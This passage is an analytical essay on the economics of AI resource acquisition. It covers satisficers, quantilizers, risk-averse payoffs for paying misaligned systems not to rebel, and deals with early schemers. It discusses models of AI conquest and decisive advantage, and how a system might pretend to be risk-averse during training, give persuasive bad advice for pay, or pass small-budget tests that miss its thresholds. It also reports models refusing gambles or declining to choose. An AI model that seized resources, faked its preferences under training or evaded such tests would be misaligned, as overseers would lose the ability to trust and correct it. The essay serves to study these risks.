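In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that an agent may keep working even after it has met a satiable goal. Suppose an AI system's goal is to make at least a million paperclips. After making them, a sensible agent would never be completely certain that it had succeeded, because it might have miscounted or its sensors might be faulty. It could therefore always raise the probability of success a little by counting again, building better sensors or making spare paperclips.

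Enough paperclips would fully meet the goal, but the agent would always benefit from more resources. It chooses by expected payoff, and extra resources raise its probability of success, which can keep approaching 1 without reaching it.

Suppose meeting the goal is worth 1, and the probability of failure after $x$ checks is $0.1 \cdot 2^{-x}$, so each check halves it. If each check also subtracts 0.001 from the payoff, the agent stops after 6, because the sixth check raises the probability of success by 0.0016 and the seventh would raise it by only 0.0008. The agent stops after 16 checks if each subtracts one millionth, after 26 if each subtracts one billionth, and never if checks subtract nothing.

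Bostrom's reply therefore works only if checking has no downside for the agent, or almost none. This is more plausible than it sounds, because once the paperclips exist, an agent that cares about nothing else has no other use for its time or the matter within reach. The only remaining downside is that checking might endanger the paperclips, for example by provoking people to interfere.

Designers who want such an agent to stop would have to write a penalty into its goal, perhaps by subtracting a little for each unit of energy it uses. The example suggests that the penalty could be tiny. It would be harder to make the penalty cover everything, including the energy that other machines use on the agent's behalf.

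### Settling for good enough

A different approach is to change how the agent chooses. In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon introduced "satisficing" for accepting a good enough option instead of looking for the best one. Simon was describing people, who rarely have the information or time to find the best option. A satisficing AI system might accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of producing a million paperclips. In the example above, it could stop after a single check.

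The weakness of a rule that accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of producing a million paperclips is that it doesn't determine which of those plans the agent picks. A plan that turns a whole continent into paperclip factories also meets the threshold. Bostrom points out that the first acceptable plan an agent thinks of might be the one that maximises the probability of success.

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, considers a satisficer that can rewrite its own program. A maximiser with the same goal would do at least as well as the satisficer, so becoming one is an acceptable plan. It may also be an easy plan to find, because the satisficer can leave all the details to its successor. However, this shows only that the satisficer would accept becoming a maximiser, not that it would want to, as the title claims. An agent that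 considers small, simple plans first might accept one of those before it ever considers rewriting itself.

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) makes the choice of action less arbitrary. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people consider fairly safe, such as those a human worker might take. It ranks these actions by expected payoff and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. Taylor proves that, for any measure of harm, the expected harm from a quantilizer is at most $1/q$ times the expected harm from picking at random from the original distribution.

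For example, suppose a worker might come up with any of 1,000 plans, all equally likely, and the plan with the highest payoff involves seizing a power station. A maximiser always chooses that plan, while a quantilizer that picks at random from the top tenth chooses it 1% of the time.

The guarantee depends on how safe the original distribution is, and it weakens as the quantilizer becomes more selective. If it picks from the top hundredth instead, the probability of seizing the power station rises to 10%. The risk also builds up over repeated decisions. After 100 independent decisions with a 1% risk each, the probability of at least one seizure is 63%.

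### A safe share or a gamble for everything

An AI system that tries to take resources from people is gambling, because the attempt could fail. In the earlier choice between a sure 10 units and a gamble on 1,000, a logarithmic payoff raised the required chance of success from 1% to about 35%. A bounded payoff can raise it much further, even if the agent never reaches the bound.

Suppose an agent can either take a guaranteed 1% of all resources or try to take everything and end up with nothing if it fails. If its payoff from a share $s$ is $s$, the guaranteed 1% is worth 0.01 and a 50% chance of everything is worth 0.5, so it gambles. If its payoff is $s/(s + 0.001)$, the guaranteed 1% is worth 0.909 and everything is worth 0.999, so it should gamble only if its chance of success is above 91%.

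| Sure share | Chance of success needed, payoff $s$ | Chance of success needed, payoff $s/(s+0.001)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 99.1% |
| 1% | 1% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 9.1% |

The number 0.001 is the share at which the agent gets half of the maximum payoff. If we replace it with 0.1, the payoff is still bounded and concave, but a sure 1% is worth giving up for a 10% chance of everything. A ceiling on the payoff discourages such gambles only if the agent can get close to it with a share that others are willing to hand over.

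### Paying AI systems to cooperate

Several researchers have built a safety proposal on this comparison. An agent is risk-averse in resources if it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with a somewhat higher average. The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) that companies should train their systems to be risk-averse in this way. If a system turned out to be misaligned, meaning it had goals its developers didn't intend, people could then pay it not to rebel.

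They recommend the payoff

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w},$$

where $w$ is the system's wealth in dollars. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. Suppose a rebellion succeeds with probability $p$ and brings the system unlimited wealth, while failure leaves it with nothing. If the system cooperates, it expects people to pay the promised sum $x$ with probability $q$. It prefers to cooperate when $q(1 - e^{-\alpha x})$ is greater than $p$. If $q$ is greater than $p$, this means

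$$x > \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{q}{q-p}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, a 50% chance of successful rebellion and a 51% chance of payment, the system must be offered about $394. At an interest rate of 10% a year, that equals a wage of roughly ten cents a day. If the system is 90% sure of payment, the offer falls to $81. At the original odds, a system whose payoff is proportional to its resources would have to be offered 98% of the universe.

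The proposal needs a bounded payoff as well as diminishing returns. Suppose a system's payoff from $w$ dollars is $\ln(1+w)$. It would give up a certain \$500 for a 50% chance of anything over \$251,000, and a successful rebellion would bring in far more. Thornley and MacAskill make the general point that with an unbounded payoff, some prize is always large enough to make the system rebel, however unlikely it is to win.

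They also warn against too much risk aversion. With a much higher $\alpha$, a system would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. Such a system would have very little incentive to take over the world, but it would persistently steal small amounts.

A CARA agent also avoids the weakness that Armstrong found in satisficers, because it maximises its bounded payoff and so has a reason not to turn into an agent with a different payoff. It doesn't become more willing to take risks as it gets richer, and if it would refuse each of many independent gambles, it would also refuse the whole set.

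A CARA agent still has a reason to acquire more, because its payoff keeps rising with wealth. It would take over the world if it could do so without risk. In the formula, no offer is large enough once $p$ is at least as high as $q$. Thornley and MacAskill accept that the scheme fails for systems that are nearly certain to win. They hope people can use less powerful systems, for which the scheme still works, to help make later ones safe.

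The idea of bargaining with AI systems predates this proposal. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) recommends deals with early misaligned systems to prevent takeover attempts by more dangerous later ones. One commenter on the piece thought the case for this extremely strong if some of these systems have bounded or diminishing payoffs at the scale of the universe, because securing their cooperation would take a very small fraction of future resources. Transformer's news article *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* explains the basic reasoning that a system with no way to cooperate can only act uncooperatively.

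### Objections to deals

The system's trust in the offer matters most in the formula, and it may be hard to get. Lukas Finnveden argues in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* (2025) that AI systems are very vulnerable because people control so much of what they see. A promise of payment could easily be a test. Pan (2026), in *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, therefore suggests prioritizing deals that both sides can verifiably complete soon, instead of trying to make long-term promises more credible.

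That is difficult for the work people would most like to buy. Steven Byrnes, commenting on an online summary of *Risk-Averse AIs*, imagines asking a system how to make a far more powerful successor safe. People might dislike honest advice and reject it. Bad advice that sounds good would earn the system $500 today, but the successor would later cause a catastrophe. A system that cares more about the $500 therefore has a stronger incentive to give the bad advice.

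Thornley replies that people should pay the basic wage whether or not they follow the advice, and add a bonus once they can judge the work. This restores the incentive only if the system expects to receive the bonus. For a bonus due in five years, the $394 in the example becomes about $633, which is still trivial. The 51% chance of payment is more demanding, since the system would have to believe that people will still be around and honouring the deal after five years of rapid change. A deferred bonus is also the kind of long-term promise that Pan would rather avoid.

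Another commenter sees some advantage in systems that gamble. A failed takeover attempt would be much more convincing evidence of danger than a laboratory's report that a system had accepted a deal, and a cautious system might wait until it was likely to win. Thornley answers that a system would try only if its chance of success were high enough, perhaps above 1%, and that this is a large risk to take for evidence. He adds that a paid system can provide evidence too, since anyone with access could give it $100, tell it to donate the money to a particular charity, and see whether it did. The commenter still leans towards risk-averse systems, if developers can choose.

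Alex Mallen objects that risk aversion conflicts with having good goals, because a system that runs a large company or tries to solve a hard safety problem has to take some risks to get resources. Thornley answers that the system needs to be risk-averse only about its own wealth. Hedge funds already pay cautious traders in ways that lead them to take risks with the fund's money. This answer seems right for a system that works for pay, but Mallen is concerned with a system that wants to do good for its own sake, whose own resources may be the same as the resources for its cause.

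Wei Dai raises the objection most relevant to nonconvex payoffs. If a system expects a winner-takes-all war, resources are almost worthless until it has enough to make victory plausible, and around that point each extra unit is worth more than the one before. This holds even if the system's payoff over final outcomes has steeply diminishing returns. Thornley accepts the reasoning but thinks the situation unlikely, because the system would have to believe that nothing short of victory could make a bad outcome less bad.

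Any process that turns resources into results only above some threshold can have the same effect as the war in Dai's example, so a concave payoff over results doesn't guarantee a concave payoff over resources.

### Training a system to want a limited amount

Roland Pihlakas, an AI researcher, proposes building limits into the objectives that developers train AI systems on. Some of these objectives would be homeostatic. Like body temperature, each would have a target range, and the system would lose payoff if it went too far above or below it. The others would have diminishing returns. Both kinds are concave, so a system with several of them would do better by balancing them than by pushing one to an extreme. This restores the conditions under which Omohundro's balance principle holds.

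A homeostatic goal is stricter than a satiable one because overshooting the target is harmful, not just useless. But the target applies to what the system does with its resources, not to how much it holds. Suppose a system has to keep a room at 20 degrees, and its payoff is minus the square of the deviation. It won't overheat the room, but a larger store of fuel makes it more likely to hold the temperature through a long winter. A 1% chance of a 50-degree deviation lowers its expected payoff as much as a certain deviation of 5 degrees, so it has a strong reason to guard against rare, large deviations. To limit the fuel as well, designers would need a separate fuel target, set at a sensible level. Pihlakas lists badly chosen targets among the risks, along with the danger that systems without such limits would outcompete those with them.

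Specifying a concave objective also doesn't ensure that a system learns it, since many different goals fit the same training rewards. Suppose developers want the CARA payoff with $\alpha = 0.01$, but the system learns

$$1 - e^{-0.01w} + 10^{-9}\,w.$$

The extra term adds less than one millionth for prizes below $1,000, so almost no choice between gambles with prizes that small would reveal it. But it adds 1,000 for a prize of a trillion dollars, so this system would give up a sure $394 for a chance of about one in a thousand at the trillion.

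Thornley and MacAskill suggest training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes of up to $100,000. That wouldn't expose this system either, because the extra term is still only 0.0001 at $100,000. Questions about astronomical sums could expose it if it answered truthfully, but a system that already had ambitious goals might pretend to be risk-averse during training. Thornley and MacAskill are still cautiously optimistic. It is easy to calculate which gamble a CARA agent should choose, so developers can reward the right choice every time. The target is also broad, since even a system that wants only paperclips is safe to deal with if it is risk-averse enough. And the intended payoff is simpler than one with an extra term, which may make it easier to learn.

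Early experiments partly support this optimism. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained language models to be risk-averse on low-stakes gambles and tested them on gambles with much higher stakes. Thornley and MacAskill say the risk aversion carried over substantially but imperfectly to astronomical stakes.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried a less direct method in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They wrote short descriptions of a risk-averse character, including the CARA formula, and trained four open-weight models to respond as if the description were always in their instructions. The training situations were open-ended and had no menus of gambles with numerical probabilities.

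Google's two Gemma models did almost as well as the same models did when shown the description, but Alibaba's two Qwen models improved much less on the standard menu of gambles. When the researchers changed the format of the decisions, the best character-trained Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for Qwen models trained on examples from the menu. When the test asked models to divide a budget freely, the models trained on examples often chose the riskiest corner solution, putting the whole budget into the gamble, even though they had learned to give cautious answers on the menu.

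As side effects, the larger Gemma model became so cautious that it refused gambles it should have accepted, and all four models showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards. Their inclination to seek wealth hardly changed. This fits the CARA payoff, under which an agent is unwilling to gamble for more wealth but still prefers having more.

Without such training, models differ widely in their attitudes to risk. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, found across 50 language models that tuning them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse. Yet Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, found that newer models are generally closer to risk-neutral than older ones. They asked models to choose between a sure payment and a 50% chance of a larger one, varying the sure amount to find where each model valued the two equally.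 Successive OpenAI models moved towards choosing the option with the higher average payoff. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Opus 5.5 often refused to choose, so the trend isn't an inevitable result of greater capability.

These choices don't directly reveal a model's payoff function. As Mikaelson and colleagues point out, someone may turn down a gamble because she dislikes risk or because she has no use for a large sum. They also tested only even odds, and they don't assume that answers about lotteries predict what a model would do as an agent. But many of the newest models seem to value both money and computer chips in proportion to the amount. If they did the same when acting on their own, they would belong in the middle column of the table of sure shares, where a 2% chance of everything is better than a certain 1%.

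## Fixed costs, thresholds and increasing returns

Some goals yield no payoff until an agent has a minimum amount of resources. Suppose an agent's payoff is 100 once it has 10 units of a resource and 0 until then, and each unit costs 6. At zero units, the marginal return is 0 and the marginal cost is 6, so the KKT conditions hold, with a multiplier $\nu$ of 6 on the lower limit. Buying one unit loses 6, and buying nine loses 54, but buying ten costs 60 and brings in 100, for a net payoff of 40. An agent that tests only small steps from zero therefore buys nothing, even though it would buy ten units if it compared complete plans.

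The agent's response to price is just as abrupt. At 9.9 per unit, it takes 10 units and gains 1, but at 10.1 it takes none, because 10 units would lose it 1. It doesn't take an intermediate amount, such as four or seven units, at any price.

Examples like this suggest that thresholds, fixed costs and increasing returns lead most agents either to leave a resource alone or to take a large amount at once. If so, someone who reasons at the margin will often predict moderate behaviour that never occurs, and will sometimes mistake an agent that is about to take a lot for one that wants nothing.

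If 1,000 units exist, the agent with the threshold takes the 10 its goal needs and leaves the other 990. An agent with the payoff $x^2$ and a cost of 3 per unit takes all 1,000. A threshold is therefore a danger to people only if reaching it leaves them too little, whereas increasing returns that never end are a danger at any scale.

### Fixed costs and long periods of inaction

A fixed cost, such as the cost of digging a mine, is one that an agent has to pay to get any of a resource, and it stays the same however much the agent takes. Fixed costs can make acquisition all-or-nothing even if the payoff is concave. The agent with the payoff $10\ln(1+x)$ and a cost of 2 per unit takes 4 units, for a net payoff of 8.09. If it also has to pay 8 to get started, it still takes 4, but if it has to pay 8.2, it takes nothing. The agent can't use the first-order condition to decide whether to start,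 because the fixed cost doesn't change with the amount taken and so doesn't appear in that condition.

The agent can't recover the fixed cost once it has paid it, so raising the price again doesn't undo the decision to start. Suppose it pays the 8 and the price then rises to 5 per unit. It still buys one unit, for a gain of 1.93 on the purchase, although it would never have paid the 8 at that price.

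Fixed costs also affect when an agent acquires resources. According to Stokey (2008), in *The Economics of Inaction*, when action has a fixed cost, inaction is the norm and adjustments are rare but large. Suppose an agent uses one unit of fuel a day, each trip to fetch fuel costs 8, and storing a unit costs 0.01 a day. Its cheapest plan is to fetch 40 units every 40 days, so an observer might watch it for a month and see it acquire nothing. If a trip cost only 0.08, the agent would fetch 4 units every four days, and the observer would see it acquire fuel within a week.

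An agent may also wait when acting would already pay. Bertola (2009), in *Options, Inaction, and Uncertainty*, illustrates this with an exam question he once set for graduate students at Princeton, about when to pick a wild mushroom. The mushroom grows at a rate $g$, picking it costs a fixed $K$, and the picker discounts the future at a rate $r$. Picking it as soon as its value reaches $K$ would gain nothing, so it is better to let it grow. The best moment comes when its value is

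$$M = \frac{r}{r-g}\,K.$$

If the mushroom grows by 3% a day and the discount rate is 5% a day, the picker should wait until it is worth 2.5 times the cost of picking it.

Bertola then adds the risk that somebody else picks the mushroom first. If that risk is $p$ a day, $r + p$ replaces $r$ in the formula. With a risk of 5% a day, the picker should act when the mushroom is worth only 1.43 times the cost. Here uncertainty favours acting sooner, though it often favours waiting, because waiting brings information. More generally, Bertola argues that the effect of uncertainty depends on the details of the problem.

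The second case may matter more for AI systems. An agent that is considering acquiring an unclaimed resource can look restrained for a long time, but the arrival of a competitor can end that restraint even if the agent's goal and the price stay the same.

### When a little information is worth nothing

Information is a resource too, and an agent may need a lot of it before any of it helps. Suppose an agent has to guess which of two sites contains ore. It thinks the northern site is 70% likely, and a correct guess is worth 1. It can buy a survey that names the right site with probability $a$, between 0.5 (a coin toss) and 1. If $a$ is below 0.7, the survey is worthless because the agent will choose the northern site whatever the survey reports. Above 0.7, the survey's value is $a - 0.7$, up to 0.3 for a perfect survey.

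Suppose a survey's cost is proportional to how far $a$ exceeds 0.5. The agent then buys a perfect survey if one costs 0.29, but no survey at all if a perfect one costs 0.31.

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved in 1984 that this pattern is common. Their theorem, as set out in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001), assumes that there are finitely many states of the world and finitely many signals. It also assumes that the probability of each signal and the agent's best decision change smoothly as the amount of information rises from zero. Under these conditions, the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero or less. Free information can't hurt, so the marginal value is exactly zero, and if information is ever useful, it must have increasing returns over some range. Agents therefore won't buy small quantities,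 their demand will jump when the price falls far enough, and they will tend to specialise in producing information.

A small amount of information has zero marginal value only under certain assumptions. If the agent in the example thinks both sites equally likely, it has no initial favourite, so a survey even slightly more accurate than chance is useful, with a value of $a - 0.5$. A survey that can produce proof is also valuable, even if it rarely does so. Suppose it never gives a false alarm but has a 10% chance of detecting ore at the southern site if there is any. The agent changes its guess only when it has proof, which makes the survey worth 0.03. Chade and Schlee identify both kinds of exception. They conclude that the conditions for a zero marginal value are strong, but that increasing returns to information are hard to rule out in any general model.

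A later paper, *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2007), gives a condition that depends only on the source of information. When it holds, the first small amount of information has zero marginal value to any decision-maker, whatever their preferences.

Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, argues that the pattern depends on how one measures information. Whitmeyer measures it by how far it moves the agent's beliefs on average. If the agent gets the most useful information of each amount, the value of information is concave and the first small amount is worth something. If the agent gets the least useful information, the first small amount is almost always worth nothing. An agent that can design its own experiments is closer to the first case, while one that depends on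 the reports people give it may be closer to the second.

An agent can therefore be restrained only because it hasn't looked into the alternative. If it is fairly sure that a small plan is best, even a rough study of a larger one may not be worth the few resources it would take. When a thorough study becomes feasible, the agent may commission it and then change its plans completely.

### An economy in which the strong take from the weak

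The agents so far have bought their resources, but *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) models an AI system that can seize them. Gans, an economist, wanted to know when a "paperclip apocalypse" would occur, in which a system that makes paperclips takes all resources. He uses Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein's jungle economy, in which a stronger agent can take everything from a weaker one. People have strengths $s$ from 0 to 1, those with strength $s$ hold $f(s)$ resources, and the total stock is $X$. The AI starts with no resources, and its payoff never falls as it gets more.

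By Proposition 1, if the AI is stronger than every person and its marginal return at $X$ is positive, the only equilibrium is for the AI to take everything.

This is a corner solution. The marginal cost of seizing resources is zero here, so the AI's marginal return at the upper limit $X$ exceeds it, and the multiplier $\mu$ is positive. The result doesn't depend on diminishing returns. Because the payoff never falls and is still rising at $X$, the full stock is better than any smaller amount, even if the payoff has flat stretches or jumps below $X$.

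But the proposition requires a positive marginal return at the total stock, and many goals don't meet this condition. The agent that needs 10 units gains nothing from the thousandth. Gans acknowledges that some resources will remain if the AI's best amount is less than $X$. He also points out that a paperclip maker fails the condition with present technology, because it can use metal and machinery but not most other things.

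The AI could try to remove that limit through research. In Gans's next model, it spends $\theta$ on technology that lets it extract $r(\theta)$ in total, which leaves $r(\theta) - \theta$ for paperclips. He assumes that research has diminishing returns, so the AI stops when one more unit of research would make only one more unit usable. For example, if $r(\theta) = 10\sqrt{\theta}$, it spends 25, extracts 50 and has 25 left for paperclips. In a world of 1,000 units, this is an interior solution, and the other 950 units stay unextracted. If the world contains only 40 units, the AI reaches a corner solution, where it spends 16 on research and extracts all 40.

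### Paying for power

Proposition 1 gives the AI its strength for free. Gans then supposes that strength $y$ costs $c(y)$, with a marginal cost that never falls. An AI with strength $y$ can seize everything held by weaker people, so its net gain is

$$\int_0^y f(s)\,ds - c(y).$$

Power adds nothing to the payoff directly. The AI wants it only for the resources it brings. By Proposition 2, the AI chooses $y = 1$ and takes everything if either of these conditions holds:

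- $f'(s) \le c''(s)$ for all $s$, and $f(1) > c'(1)$.
- $f(s) > c'(s)$ for all $s$.

Under the first condition, the net gain is concave and still rising when the AI reaches the strongest person. Under the second, every step up in strength increases the net gain. The first condition is a special case of the second, because the slope of a concave function never increases, so if it is positive at the end, it is positive throughout. Both results also assume that the AI always has a use for more resources. An AI with a satiable goal could stop once it had enough.

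Suppose everyone holds the same amount, so that $f(s) = 1$. If power costs $0.4y^2$, the marginal cost at $y = 1$ is 0.8, which is less than 1, so the AI takes everything. If power costs $y^2$, the marginal cost reaches 1 at $y = 0.5$, so the AI robs the weaker half of the population and leaves the stronger half alone. This model of conquest can therefore also have an interior solution, depending on the cost of power.

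Proposition 2 gives sufficient conditions, not necessary ones. A case that Gans doesn't consider shows what can happen outside them. Suppose stronger people hold more, with $f(s) = 2s$, and power costs $0.6y$. The total stock is 1, and the net gain is

$$y^2 - 0.6y.$$

Both conditions fail, because overpowering anyone weaker than 0.3 costs more than that person holds. The first-order condition holds at $y = 0.3$, but the net gain is at its minimum there, −0.09. The net gain is highest at $y = 1$, where it is 0.4, so total conquest is the best plan even though small conquests lose resources.

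The AI may still be unable to reach the top. Gans adds a requirement that the AI must already have seized enough to cover the cost of its next increase in power. This requirement doesn't stop the AI when every step brings in more than it costs. In the new case, seizures cover the cost only above $y = 0.6$, where $y^2$ exceeds $0.6y$. An AI that starts with nothing can't get there, so it stays at zero even though it would gain 0.4 by reaching the top.

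A small amount of starting wealth changes this. With wealth $w$, the AI needs $w + y^2$ to be at least $0.6y$ at every stage. The hardest stage is $y = 0.3$, which requires starting wealth of 0.09. If two AIs have the same goal and abilities but one starts with 0.08 and the other with 0.1, the first would run out at $y = 0.2$ and lose everything it had, so it does better not to start. The second completes every stage and finishes with 0.5.

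Lack of funds is therefore weak protection, because a loan, a gift or honest work could supply the missing 0.01. Gans notes that philosophers usually expect an AI to get started by persuading people or trading services with them.

The model also rules out coalitions, which is its least realistic assumption, since people have police forces and armies. If people defended each other so well that the AI could seize nothing until its strength reached 1, it would need 0.6 in advance instead of 0.09, and more if the coalition were stronger than its strongest member. An AI that could cross this higher threshold would still gain 0.4. As a separate reason for restraint, Gans argues that an AI might avoid creating the specialised successor it would need for conquest.

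### Starting points that decide the outcome

Economists have studied similar thresholds in the growth of whole economies. Skiba (1978), in *Optimal Growth with a Convex-Concave Production Function*, analysed an economy that has to divide its output between consumption and investment, and whose production has increasing returns when it has little capital and diminishing returns when it has a lot. Akao, Kamihigashi and Nishimura (2019), in *Critical capital stock in a continuous time growth model*, explain that such an economy can have a critical amount of capital. If it starts below that amount, the best plan is to consume the capital until almost none is left, but if it starts above, the best plan is to build capital up to a high level and keep it there. Skiba suggested that such a threshold exists, and Dechert and Nishimura proved it in 1983.

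The AI with 0.08 in the last example had too few resources to grow. An economy below Skiba's threshold may be able to grow but have no good reason to, because growing would mean giving up too much consumption for too long.

In a one-year version, an agent with $k$ units can either spend them on its goal today, for a payoff of 1 each, or invest them and receive $k^2/10$ units a year later. If a payoff next year counts for 90% as much as one today, investing is better when $k$ is above 11.1. An agent with 10 units therefore spends them all, while an agent with 12 invests them all. If next year's payoff counts for only half as much, the threshold rises to 20.

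In the full model too, the critical amount rises with the discount rate. If we read the discount rates in Akao and colleagues' numerical example as yearly, the economy grows from any starting point at rates up to 0.1%. Between 0.1% and about 12.6%, whether it grows or runs down its capital depends on the starting point. Between about 12.6% and 16.3%, the result depends on how much consumers dislike uneven consumption, because a strong dislike discourages them from consuming capital now and having little later. Above 16.3%, the economy runs down its capital from any starting point.

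These results suggest that patience matters as much as the goal. If an AI system cared about the distant future almost as much as the present, accumulation could be its best plan from nearly any starting level of resources. An impatient system with the same goal might spend whatever it had. The models that Dhoot and colleagues trained to be risk-averse also became less patient. This looked like an unwanted side effect, but in a growth model like Skiba's it would make accumulation less attractive.

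Starting resources also complicate the theorems about what most goals would favour. Two systems with the same goal can behave in opposite ways because one began with slightly more. At the critical amount, there are usually two equally good plans, one that builds up resources and one that runs them down, so even someone who knew the system's goal and resources exactly couldn't predict what it will do.

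### Decisive advantage

The highest threshold in the AI debate is the point at which one actor becomes too strong for all the others to stop. Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination is "decisive strategic advantage". If such a point exists, Wei Dai's objection to relying on diminishing returns applies, so it matters whether a moderate lead can become a decisive one.

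In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a machine more intelligent than people could design a better one, which could then design a still better one. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) was an early attempt to treat this as a question about investment. Yudkowsky argued that the result depends on the returns from reinvesting intelligence in more intelligence. He represented these returns with $k$, a number borrowed from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to.

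If one unit of improvement leads to $k$ further units, and each of those to $k$ more, the total is

$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k} \quad \text{when } k < 1.$$

At $k = 0.5$ the total is 2, at $k = 0.99$ it is 100, and at $k = 1$ or above it has no limit. Near $k = 1$, a small difference in returns can therefore separate a modest improvement from continuing growth, even though no single step has large returns.

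Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first artificial nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks at the University of Chicago. Adding bricks raised $k$ because a neutron became more likely to hit a uranium atom before escaping. Enrico Fermi had calculated that $k$ would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. When his team withdrew a control rod on 2 December 1942, $k$ reached 1.0006, and the reaction rate doubled every two minutes until they stopped it. The effects of adding the first 56 layers would have been a poor guide to the effect of adding the next.

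Yudkowsky allowed that AI might not resemble a nuclear pile. If each further gain in performance requires exponentially more computing, he noted, the returns to reinvestment shrink quickly and the process fizzles out. He also set motives aside and asked how fast a system could improve if it tried to, relying on Omohundro and Bostrom for the claim that it would want to.

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, has since published a formal model of a related question. In Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, two economies compete over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any work people can do. One is ahead in the quality of its technology and in how widely it uses it. Let $q$ and $d$ be the sizes of these two leads. In the simplest case, when hardware is plentiful and any head start has faded,

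$$\dot q = -a\,q + \beta\,d, \qquad \dot d = \rho\,q - b\,d,$$

where the dots mark rates of change. The follower catches up at the rates $a$ and $b$ by copying and investing. Wider use improves the leader's technology at the rate $\beta$, and better technology leads to wider use at the rate $\rho$. If the follower would otherwise catch up on both, the leads still grow whenever

$$\beta\rho > ab.$$

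If both catch-up rates are 0.2 a year and $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both 0.1, two equal leads halve about every seven years. If $\beta$ and $\rho$ are 0.3 instead, the leads double about every seven years. In this model, leads of any size grow if the feedback is strong enough and fade otherwise. In Skiba's model, by contrast, the starting amount can decide the outcome.

Scarce hardware holds the leader back at first. But if the leader spends its extra income on more hardware, and this leads to wider use and better technology, the scarcity can later protect its lead.

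Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with parameters drawn from wide ranges. In 20–24% of them, depending on the scenario, the gap between leader and follower tended to close. In 39–62%, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the gap tended to widen slowly, and the leader's income was on average about 30% higher after 20 years. A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed how often the gap closed.

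Sytsma presents these results as a map of possible regimes, not a forecast, so the percentages aren't probabilities. The large share of diverging runs partly reflects the range he chose for $a$ in the equations above. He drew $a$ evenly from a range in which five-eighths of the values are negative, meaning that technology directly speeds up its own improvement. A negative $a$ always leads to divergence in the simplest version of the model. About 96% of the extreme outcomes had a negative $a$. The model also assumes that feedback stays equally strong as the gap grows. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap would become very large but stay finite.

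The more important limit for the convergence claim is that the model describes a capacity for dominance, which Sytsma explicitly separates from the intention to use it. A group a hundred times richer than its rival could still leave the rival alone. The model also assumes that people keep AI systems under control, so the competitors are groups of people. Concluding that an AI system would take everything also requires a payoff that is still rising at that scale, as in Gans's first proposition.

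The model does support the claim that, if feedback is strong, an agent that would benefit from dominance has a reason to acquire resources early, because a small lead takes few resources to build and will then grow by itself. Its rivals have the same reason to act early. In Sytsma's simulations, a follower gained much more by intervening while the gap was small.

### What restraint shows about later behaviour

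With a smooth, strictly concave payoff and a constant price, an agent that takes nothing today will take only a little if conditions change a little. With thresholds or increasing returns, the same small change may lead it to take a lot. The table shows how the best amount for each of three agents changes with the price or the limit on what it can acquire.

| Payoff | Price 10.1, limit 10 | Price 9.9, limit 10 | Price 10.1, limit 20 |
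|---|---|---|---|
| $10\ln(1+x)$ | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 100 if $x \ge 10$, otherwise 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| $x^2$ | 0 | 10 | 20 |

In the first column, all three agents abstain, so an observer could not tell them apart. A 2% price cut has almost no effect on the first agent but leads the other two to take everything available. Doubling the limit affects only the third agent.

An agent's restraint at one price is still evidence of how it will respond to lower prices. An agent that abstains at a price of 10.1 with 10 units available can't value any amount up to 10 at more than 10.1 per unit. If the price falls by 0.2, it can therefore gain at most 2 from acquiring resources, and the two agents that take 10 units gain only 1 each. Any penalty above 1 would make them abstain again. Just after the price crosses a threshold, an agent may take a great deal but gain little from it, so a small penalty can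 deter it. The penalty needed grows as the price keeps falling. At a price of 5, the same two agents gain 50 each.

There is no such warning when an agent's means grow. The first column shows what the third agent does with up to 10 units available, but not how it values 20. When the limit doubles, it gains 198. If the payoff has a jump, even a slight increase in means can matter a lot. At the price of 6, the agent that needs 10 units takes nothing if only 9 are available, but gains 40 if 10 are.

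For AI systems, costs can fall as technology improves, and means can grow when people give a system more money, computing power or access. A company might test a system with a small budget under close monitoring, find that it acquires nothing beyond its task, and conclude that it has no tendency to acquire resources. The test supports that conclusion only if the system's payoff has no threshold above the test budget. It would be just as unsafe to conclude that the system will keep acquiring resources once it has a larger budget, because many thresholds are never reached and some agents stop acquiring resources after crossing one.

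The inference works in one direction. If an agent would rather take nothing when resources are plentiful and easy to acquire, it will also take nothing when they are scarcer or harder to acquire, whatever the shape of its payoff. The most informative tests would therefore make large amounts of resources very easy for a system to acquire, but these tests are also the hardest to run safely.

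## Specialising and trading instead of accumulating

Increasing returns can lead an agent to do one thing on a large scale and buy the rest, rather than take everything within reach. A dentist who buys food and cars lives better than one who also tries to grow wheat and build cars. A capable AI system might specialise in the same way, leaving most resources with the people who already use them and trading for what it needs. It could gain from this even if it outperformed people at everything.

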